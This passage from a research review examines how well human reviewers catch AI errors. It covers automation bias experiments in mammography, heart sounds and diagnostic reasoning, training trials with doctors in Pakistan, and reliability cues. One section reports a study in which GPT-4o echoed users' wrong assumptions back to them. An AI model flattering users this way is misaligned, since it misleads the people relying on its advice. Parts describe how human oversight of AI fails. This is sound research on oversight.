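Reviewers can adjust their effort sensibly only if they know roughly how often the AI is wrong, and a loan officer seldom does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on AI reviewers, so its results are not direct evidence about people. The researchers counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking a whole draft saved time on average once the chance of an error passed 4.5%. When the researchers gave the AI reviewers the true error rate, the reviewers checked either everything or nothing in nearly every case, and they switched near that threshold.

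### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A better AI lowers e, but it probably lowers d as well. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises human-factors research which found that people watching for a rare signal miss a larger share of the signals as they become rarer and the watch gets longer, and that operators check a machine less when it fails less often. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that checking less is partly rational, because someone with other work to do gains little from checking a system that is nearly always right. After a long spell without bad consequences, checking less can become "learned carelessness".

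The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Edakoth, Howard and Shuggi (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, gave 801 people pairs of faces that four commercial face recognition algorithms had wrongly matched. The reviewers caught some of the false matches but did worse at stricter security settings. At a strict setting, the algorithm accepts only pairs it scores as very similar, which presumably look similar to people too. The errors would then be difficult to detect and not just rare, although the experiment didn't test the effect of rarity. The reviewers' performance also varied with the algorithm, so a hospital that changes its AI supplier can't assume that its doctors will catch errors at the same rate.

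Skill may fade as well, an old worry of Bainbridge's that the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) revives.

If the loan officers' detection rate halves to 30% while f stays at 4%, the break-even error rate rises from 6.25% to nearly 12%. An inattentive reviewer might also make fewer false overrides, and review would then have less effect either way. It is worse if a reviewer stops noticing errors but still feels obliged to change something. Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed oversight jobs who override outputs to feel needed.

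Even e can be hard to measure. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a comparison in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written clinical notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. With d at 60% and f at 4%, review would leave the error rate almost unchanged if the clinicians' figure was right, and nearly halve it if the automated reviewer's was. A hospital using either figure alone could make the wrong decision about whether to pay for review.

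### How people and AI perform together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems. The comparisons use Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

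On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The first figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know whether an AI tool helps its radiologists. A bank deciding whether loan officers should review an automated model's decisions needs a comparison with the model alone, and that result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

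In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds, so its error rate e was 27% in both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so human involvement raised the error rate from 27% to 31%. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which cut the error rate to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, review works best on tasks that people already do well, where the organisation has the least reason to use AI.

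Those experiments predate most generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in 2024, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The shortfall was larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have really grown. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory and other features of those experiments could explain the difference. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. The researchers also excluded papers that had not passed peer review, which probably leaves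 out most tests of the newest models.

Neither analysis shows conclusively what happens in hospitals or banks, because many participants were students or online workers and results varied widely between experiments. It is also hard to tell from an average score how serious the errors are. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a doctor who slightly lowers an AI's average accuracy but prevents its one fatal mistake is providing good oversight.

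### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, which is the ability to change the outcome, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know how to avert it. They also need self-control, which a bored or exhausted person may lose, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. If the reports are right, Cigna's medical directors lacked epistemic access, while the staff targets at naviHealth would have affected the coordinators' intentions.

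According to Sterz and colleagues, training can support all four conditions, and time pressure can undermine both power and knowledge. Accountability can help or hurt, since a loan officer who must write a report after each override may check more carefully, or may leave a suspected error uncorrected to avoid the paperwork. *It's still not magic*, Patel's report on AI risks in finance, similarly lists time, expertise, authority and confidence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the job should feel meaningful, because an organisation can't order people to have good intentions.

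The conditions help explain why a check failed, but they are less useful for predicting whether one will work. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because that depends on the context. A radiologist can have full authority, the original images, a clear head and good intentions, and still wrongly overrule 4% of correct readings. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how often the AI is wrong.

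### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, and compared what they require of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

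The policies nevertheless make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because people assume that a human reviewer will catch its mistakes. They also shift the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employee who operates it. When police in Detroit arrested a man after a false face recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed the investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or dropped.

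His argument fits Cigna well, where on the former employees' account the doctor's signature mainly made the denials permissible.

There are good reasons to doubt the claim that people can't oversee AI decisions. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises a study of call workers who used a risk score to help decide which cases to take further. When the score was wrongly low, they used their experience and other information to take up cases it would have left out. Sterz and colleagues consider the research mixed, and failures by reviewers who lack time and useful information are poor evidence about reviewers who have both. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight somewhat, but doubts that training can remove automation bias.

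He also argues that even perfect oversight would make unjust systems look more legitimate. This is a serious objection to tools that critics think nobody should use, such as police face recognition. It is much weaker against software for detecting bleeding in the brain, because few people object to that purpose. If good human review makes hospitals more willing to adopt such software, patients may benefit.

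His proposed remedy doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing and show in experiments, first with lay participants and then with practitioners, that people can oversee it. The public or its representatives would have to approve, and the agency would track overrides afterwards. A bank has no electorate, so its board or supervisor would have to approve instead. But it can run the same experiments to find out whether its reviewers remove more errors than they add.

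### How an organisation's knowledge could help

The case for organisational AI literacy is a chain of four links, and a failure in any of them can break it.

| Link | What it should change | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Know how and where the AI fails | A realistic estimate of e for each kind of case | Staff predict where the AI will fail, and an independent audit then finds the actual errors |
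| Choose suitable tasks and design the review | Lower e, with reviewers looking at the cases where they help | Error rates before and after a redesign, compared with similar sites that made no change |
| Give reviewers time, information and authority | Higher d without a matching rise in f | Experiments that randomly vary minutes per case or the evidence on screen, and measure both rates |
| Monitor results and correct faults | Lower e over time, and early warning if d falls | How long known faults last in organisations with and without monitoring |

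The second link may have the largest effect. Suppose the bank whose AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases learns that 20 of them come from one fault in reading scanned documents, and has the fault fixed. That leaves 30 errors without any human review. But if the bank still sends every case to the loan officers, they will raise the total to about 51, so knowing the fault is gone is useful only if the bank also cuts back the review.

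Knowledge may not lead to better design if the errors are profitable, as Cigna's forecasts suggest. A test of the second link should therefore include both organisations that lose money by fixing the AI and those that gain.

People often confuse the third link with teaching reviewers about AI. But a course does not give reviewers more time, nor does it change the design and context, which *Automation bias in the AI Act* names among the causes of automation bias. An experiment should therefore compare reviewers who get the course, extra time, both or neither. Experiments with doctors show how to measure the detection rate, by giving them advice that the researchers know is wrong. Measuring false overrides as well requires correct advice.

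Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which checks single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report may not know that colleagues corrected the same mistake ten times that week. Someone who sees all the corrections can have the system retrained. Hospitals and banks can also plant known errors among the cases to check whether reviewers are becoming less likely to catch them.

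An organisation could have a document for each link in the chain (a risk register, a review policy, a staffing plan and a dashboard) and still let through as many wrong decisions as before. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes the choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. Only the empirical tests assess the chain as a whole.

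Comparing well-informed hospitals with the rest wouldn't be enough either, since a hospital that can afford AI specialists can probably also afford more radiologists. A fairer test would be to randomly assign hospitals to get help with all four links either now or a year later, and then compare how many wrong decisions reach patients in each group during that year.

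## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong AI advice

To measure how often doctors catch AI errors, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, and in a working hospital they may find out late or never. In experiments, they therefore use cases with a known answer. They attach wrong advice to some of the cases, tell doctors that the advice comes from an AI, and count how often the doctors follow it.

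If doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, the advice sways them. To find out whether they would have done better without the AI, researchers also need to test the same doctors alone, and some experiments don't do this.

### Mammograms with false suggestions

In an early and much-cited experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

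| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. If an AI were wrong in 30% of cases, these rates would leave errors in about 38% of cases after review by the inexperienced group and 29% after review by the very experienced group, barely fewer than the AI would make alone.

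Every mammogram came with an AI suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 images without one. A radiologist could also reject the AI's answer and still choose a wrong one, because BI-RADS has several categories. The share who followed the AI may therefore be lower than the table suggests.

Later studies differ on how much experience protects doctors against wrong AI advice. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on brain scans, including some on which the AI had marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when they used it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. However, each group contributed only 30 such readings. *The impact of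 AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography pilot, found no significant difference in errors between more and less experienced readers.

The kind of error may matter as much as the reader's experience. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these cases less, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. But Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that they coped well with false alarms.

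These studies are small, but they suggest that experience protects better against errors of commission than against errors of omission, such as the missed bleed at the bottom of the queue. With an error of commission, the reader can look at the marked spot and see that nothing is wrong.

Doctors don't always defer more to a machine than to a person. In Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either a commercial AI or a radiologist read each mammogram first, and another radiologist then checked that reading. None of the AI's errors were planted. The odds that the second reader corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the AI had made the mistake than when a radiologist had. Second readers also made more corrections when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person (19.1% of cases,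 compared with 13.6% when they didn't know).

The same experiment provides both of the rates needed to judge a reviewer. Across AI and human first readings together, the second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong readings (a detection rate of 48%) and made 68 of 1,314 right ones wrong (a false override rate of 5%). This cut the share of wrong readings from 25% to 17%. The second readers were better at removing false alarms (49%) than at finding cancers that the first reader had missed (38%). Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first than when a radiologist did (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

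### A heart-sound AI that stops working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) examined whether doctors notice when an AI that has worked well begins to fail. Their 48 German-speaking participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced doctors, all of whom they call physicians.

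Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones, saw two visual displays of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the final block, they also paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

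The participants' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected about 58% of the wrong recommendations and followed the other 42%.

In the first block, the AI was 90% accurate, and participants would have scored higher by accepting all its recommendations. In the other three blocks, their checking improved on the AI's own decisions, but they still did worse than doctors working without the AI.

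Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned it when asked open questions afterwards, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the AI had just been wrong ten times in a row. The researchers never told participants the right diagnosis, so participants had only their own judgement to help them spot the errors.

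#### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. This method, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is meant to make people work through the evidence first, so that they treat the AI's answer as a second opinion rather than a starting point.

The experiment gave no evidence that deciding first protects against a failing AI. The two groups performed about equally well overall, but in the last block the participants who decided first did worse, at 52.08% against 64.58%. That gap is a little more than one heart sound in ten, and each group had 24 people, so it is weak evidence that deciding first does harm.

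The accuracy of participants' first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, even in the last one, where the sound and the display didn't match. In that block the AI was always wrong and the final answers were worse than the first ones, so participants must have given up correct answers after seeing its recommendation. Forming an independent opinion first is therefore a safeguard only if the doctor is prepared to stick to it. Participants' confidence in their first answers also fell, and sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

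A hospital could still benefit from recording doctors' first answers. Comparing them with the AI's output would show disagreements rising as the AI failed, even if every doctor eventually accepted its advice. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers, with tools that track results across many patients, may be better placed to spot a malfunction than a doctor who sees one patient at a time.

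The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the drop in the last block. The researchers also can't be sure how much of the drop came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatched displays. The stable first answers suggest that the mismatch alone did little damage, although a group of 24 is too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Recoveries that contradict the AI

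In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) let doctors see the results of their decisions to find out whether they would do better. They ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors recruited online, who had more than ten years of experience on average.

The doctors treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

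| | Drug that works | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Doctors' rating of the drug for "high sensitivity" patients, out of 100 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Doctors' rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

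When the drug worked, the best policy was to give it to everyone. By withholding it, the average doctor lost nearly seven expected recoveries among the 30 patients with the "low" label, and fewer than two among the 30 with the "high" label.

Doctors treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of them recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A doctor who compared only these overall rates would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, the doctor had to look only at patients who had received the drug, 70% of whom recovered whatever their label.

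That excuse doesn't apply to the useless drug, since patients in both groups recovered equally often with or without it. The doctors still rated it as moderately effective, and as more effective for the patients the AI had labelled "high sensitivity". This is the stronger of the two results, though the doctors had left only about 7 in 30 of the "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had few to compare with the treated ones.

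The researchers asked the doctors about the AI's reliability only once, after the experiment with the working drug, so it is unknown whether the recoveries changed the doctors' trust in the AI. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5. Neither that rating nor the doctors' general attitude to AI had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug, which is another reason not to treat surveys of trust as a measure of reliance.

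The experiments also cannot show that the doctors followed the labels because an AI had produced them, since no group saw the patients without labels or with labels from a human expert. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made similar mistakes with labels that the instructions did not attribute to AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) also cites *Do as AI say* (2021), in which wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Part of what looks like automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice.

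Some of that readiness is sensible. Vinas and colleagues accept that doctors who knew nothing about the disease, and had not been told whether the AI was experimental, may reasonably have assumed that someone had tested it. Doctors also learn in training to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of their early decisions, but it is less convincing for their ratings, which they gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

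### From the experiment to the ward

These experiments exaggerate how many wrong decisions an AI would cause. The very experienced radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment failed to correct 54.5% of the wrong suggestions. At that rate, 30 wrong suggestions in every 100 would leave about 16 errors, while 3 in every 100 would leave fewer than 2.

The experiments may overstate how often doctors catch AI errors, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A radiologist whose AI is wrong once in several hundred scans might catch a smaller share of its errors than the participants did.

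The results also depend on which errors the researchers plant. Some of a real AI's mistakes are obvious to a person and others are not. In the study with the commercial AI, Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers dismissed 63% of the false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign lumps. An experiment with mostly obvious errors would make doctors look more vigilant than they are, and one with mostly subtle errors would make them look less vigilant.

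Other features of the experiments push the measured over-reliance up or down.

| Feature of the experiments | Likely effect on measured over-reliance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invented patients, with little information beyond the AI's advice | Inflates it | A real doctor can use the patient's history or order another test |
| Many students and junior doctors | Probably inflates it | Novices were easier to mislead in some reading studies, though experience made no difference to the heart-sound results |
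| No patient can come to harm | Probably inflates it | Participants have less reason to check again |
| A claim of high accuracy, or a run of correct answers at the start | Inflates it if the hospital's own AI has a weaker record | Deferring to an AI with a good record is more reasonable |
| Little time pressure and few interruptions | Shrinks it | Checking is easier than on a busy ward |
| Participants know that researchers are watching | Probably shrinks it | People may take more care |
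| A short session in place of months of use | Shrinks it | Habits have no time to form, and skills have no time to fade, as they may have done among Polish doctors who used AI in colonoscopy |

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a higher share of cancers may unconsciously shift how much evidence a radiologist wants before flagging an image. In a test set with many cancers, radiologists who expect cancer may find more of those the AI misses, but may also accept more of its false alarms.

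Nobody has measured the net effect of all these influences. In one experiment, a deliberately biased AI cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. An accompanying editorial, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predicts that the time pressure many clinicians face would make matters worse. Sánchez is more cautious about the mammography experiments, treating them as proof that doctors are susceptible to wrong advice but not as estimates of the effect's size in routine screening. The evidence better supports Sánchez's view, because no hospital combines a 30% error rate, an invented AI and readings without consequences.

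Planted-error experiments also leave out most of what an AI does well. Hall (2025) reported that 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms were somewhat better overall at telling cancers from healthy breasts when they used a commercial AI, with no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. A hospital deciding whether to use such a tool needs results from both kinds of study, weighted by how often its own AI is right.

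Differences between groups within an experiment probably carry over to practice better than the absolute percentages, because both groups work under the same artificial conditions. The heart-sound result is therefore a reason for a hospital to test cognitive forcing before relying on it, even if its doctors would never face an AI that is wrong ten times in a row. A lack of training can't fully explain why wrong advice misleads doctors. Most participants in these experiments had no special preparation for the AI's mistakes, but doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when an LLM gave them wrong advice.

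## Experiments on AI training and other ways to reduce over-reliance

A direct test of training would randomly assign half of a group of doctors to take a course, then show all of them the same mixture of right and wrong AI advice. The course works if the trained half catches more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. Experiments like this are rare, especially with professionals. Three trials in Pakistan come closest to hospital practice, but all their participants received training, so the trials can't show how much of the doctors' behaviour comes from it.

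### Three trials with trained doctors in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), ran the trials with colleagues. In each one, doctors had about 75 minutes to diagnose up to six written fictional cases (vignettes). Graders scored the doctors' reasoning as a percentage, with marks for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

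| | LLM access | Flawed advice | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 58 | 44 | 72 |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | ChatGPT-5.1 |
| What one group had | The LLM and conventional resources | Advice with errors in three of six cases | Advice with errors in three of six cases, plus two cues about its reliability |
| What the other group had | Conventional resources only | Advice without planted errors | The same flawed advice without the cues |
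| Difference in score (95% confidence interval) | +27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) | +7.6 points (1.4 to 13.9) |
| Untrained doctors | None | None | None |

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors with an LLM scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%, and both groups took about ten minutes per case. But the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Those doctors may have rejected good advice or prompted the LLM poorly.

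If the doctors had copied the LLM's answer every time, their average would have risen, but some decisions would have been worse. The doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seems to have missed.

Comparing the Pakistani trial with an American one can't show how much of the 27.5-point difference came from the training. In the American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, as Sánchez reports, although GPT-4 alone did far better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that LLMs help doctors more when they come with AI-literacy training. However, the Pakistani doctors had far more room to improve, since they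 scored 42.6% without an LLM, compared with 74% for the American doctors. The trials also used different models.

#### When the advice is wrong

The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. One group received ChatGPT recommendations with planted errors in half of the cases, and the other received recommendations with no planted errors. The doctors could ignore the recommendations, and about 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with planted errors scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the other group, and its first-choice diagnoses were right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5%. After statistical adjustment, the gaps grew to 14.0 points for scores and 18.3 points for first-choice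 diagnoses.

The researchers conclude that wrong advice misleads even trained doctors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can show at most that 20 hours of training does not remove over-reliance. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30, in which case the course would be well worth the time.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, since a wrong page in a textbook might have misled the same doctors just as badly. They are right that the trial does not demonstrate automation bias, because it had no comparison group that received the same wrong advice from a human source. *Do as AI say* supports their objection, as it found that wrong advice did about equal harm whichever source the doctors believed it came from.

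A doctor's reason for accepting a wrong diagnosis doesn't change the harm to the patient, but it does affect how the course should be designed. If doctors accept any fluent and plausible advice, lessons on how LLMs work won't address the problem, and practice in checking recommendations against the patient's record would be more useful.

The trial's choice of comparison group seems a more serious weakness. That group had correct advice for every case, so the 14-point gap combines the harm of being misled with the loss of good help. A doctor who spotted and rejected every planted error would still have had to solve three cases unaided. Doctors without an LLM scored only 42.6% in the earlier trial. If that figure carried over, rejecting all the bad advice would lower scores by about 42 points on half of the cases, or 21 points on average, which is more than the doctors lost. This is only a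 rough check because the cases and doctors were different, but it means that the gap alone doesn't prove that anyone copied a mistake. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing the same people twice. After a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, 185 American medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The rankings of 65 students improved and those of 26 got worse. Some of the 26 may have changed their minds for other reasons, but all of them had given a better answer before using the AI. This is more direct evidence that AI can still mislead people who have had some training, although one lecture is much less training than 20 hours.

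#### A traffic light beside the advice

In their next trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues kept the training the same and added cues to the screen. All 72 doctors had AI training and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which had serious errors in the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, which was the same for every case. The other was a score and a coloured light for each case, based on how confident three LLMs were that the recommendation was right.

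According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light turned red if the average confidence of the three models fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy. With a benchmark of 90%, for example, an average of 85% would show red. The light was orange if the average was at or above the benchmark but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 was to rate advice that came largely from itself.

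Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them. No group saw only one cue, so the experiment cannot show which one raised the scores. The light is the more likely cause, because doctors could use it to identify the three cases to worry about. A benchmark figure alone can backfire, as the reported accuracy may have done in the heart-sound experiment.

The result is also hard to apply to a hospital because the researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, and an LLM that rates an altered recommendation may detect the inconsistency. An LLM's own mistakes could be harder for similar models to detect, because they may have learned the same error. A light that stays green for such a mistake could be worse than no light. Before relying on one, a hospital would need to know how often it turns red for errors that weren't added deliberately.

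### Trained and untrained people compared

There is a sensible case for training because it can correct misconceptions about LLMs. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often rely on LLMs without knowing how the models' answers go wrong. For example, an LLM may explain its answer inconsistently or in a way that doesn't match how it reached it. They also suggest giving users simple reports on how a model can be expected to behave, because a benchmark score of 85% means little to most people.

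There is less evidence that teaching changes decisions. One of the few direct tests is *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, a 2025 preprint co-written by Aru. Some high-school students read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, and others did not. They all then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT suggestions, half of which were wrong. The text did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong suggestions, but it made them ignore more correct ones. It therefore raised the false override rate without a clear gain in the detection rate, which increases errors when the AI is reasonably accurate.

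*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which cites that preprint, reports a more encouraging result, that an AI-literacy workshop improved how school students managed their use of an LLM in a science task. The results could differ because a workshop lets people practise, which a page of text does not. The students' descriptions of their own habits did not predict what they did.

Many studies measure AI literacy by asking people to rate their own, but a higher rating after training is not evidence that someone will catch a wrong diagnosis or a misread bank statement. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on whether AI can persuade people, American adults played the part of an LLM going through its training. They then rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. Trust in AI fell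 by almost the same amount in both groups (0.43 and 0.37 points), perhaps because the control group's material also discussed the limits of AI.

When people write their own questions to a chatbot, training them can also change what it says. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. Sixty adults with little chatbot experience ranked items by usefulness for surviving an emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then made a final one. The more wrong items a person put in the first ranking, the more wrong items appeared in the AI's advice. A doctor who tells a chatbot which diagnosis they suspect could get the same diagnosis back and mistake it for a second opinion.

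Everyone in this experiment watched a short video on AI literacy. One group then learned general rules for writing prompts, and the other learned to keep their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence. After the second kind of training, the AI was much less likely to repeat a wrong item at the same place in the ranking, but it did not repeat fewer wrong items overall, and the participants' final rankings were no more accurate. The researchers conclude that prompting skills and AI literacy may not be enough and that the systems themselves need to change. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

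None of these comparisons involved doctors or loan officers doing their own jobs, and the courses were much shorter than the 20 hours in Pakistan. So it is still quite possible that long, practical training helps professionals, but a hospital that buys it today does so without firm evidence that it works.

### Knowing about AI and judging one's own work

A well-trained reviewer should at least know when to ask for a second opinion, which requires judging accurately how likely their own answer is to be right. Knowing more about AI may not improve that judgement. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had people solve reasoning problems with ChatGPT's help. Participants overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) draws on this work in discussing how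 AI can weaken the link between how well people perform and how well they think they perform.

The study compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it doesn't show that a course would make anyone a worse judge. Naturally confident people may be more likely to learn about AI. Still, the result is a reason not to let the staff member who knows most about AI decide which files need no second look.

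People can also be underconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their score on a final six-question test. On average, they underestimated it by between half a question and one question in every condition. Some participants had received feedback meant to make them think about their own understanding. According to the paper, this feedback reduced how much they left to the AI, but it did not significantly improve the accuracy of their predictions. Nor did it make their confidence a better guide to which of their answers were right. If these results hold, people can learn to rely on an AI less without learning when they should rely on it.

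The medical students in Hayden and colleagues' exercise had a similar difficulty. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had improved their rankings. Students whose rankings improved and students whose rankings got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. A hospital will therefore learn little about an AI's effect on its doctors' accuracy by asking them whether it helped.

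Experience with AI may also change which presentations mislead people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, people without AI experience switched most often after seeing written explanations (73.3% of the time), while experienced users switched most often after seeing bar charts (59.0%). When participants were wrong and the AI was right, experienced users switched slightly less often than the others (47.1% against 51.0%). That gap is small, but it does not support the idea that familiarity with AI leads to appropriate reliance.

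### Explanations and other changes to the screen

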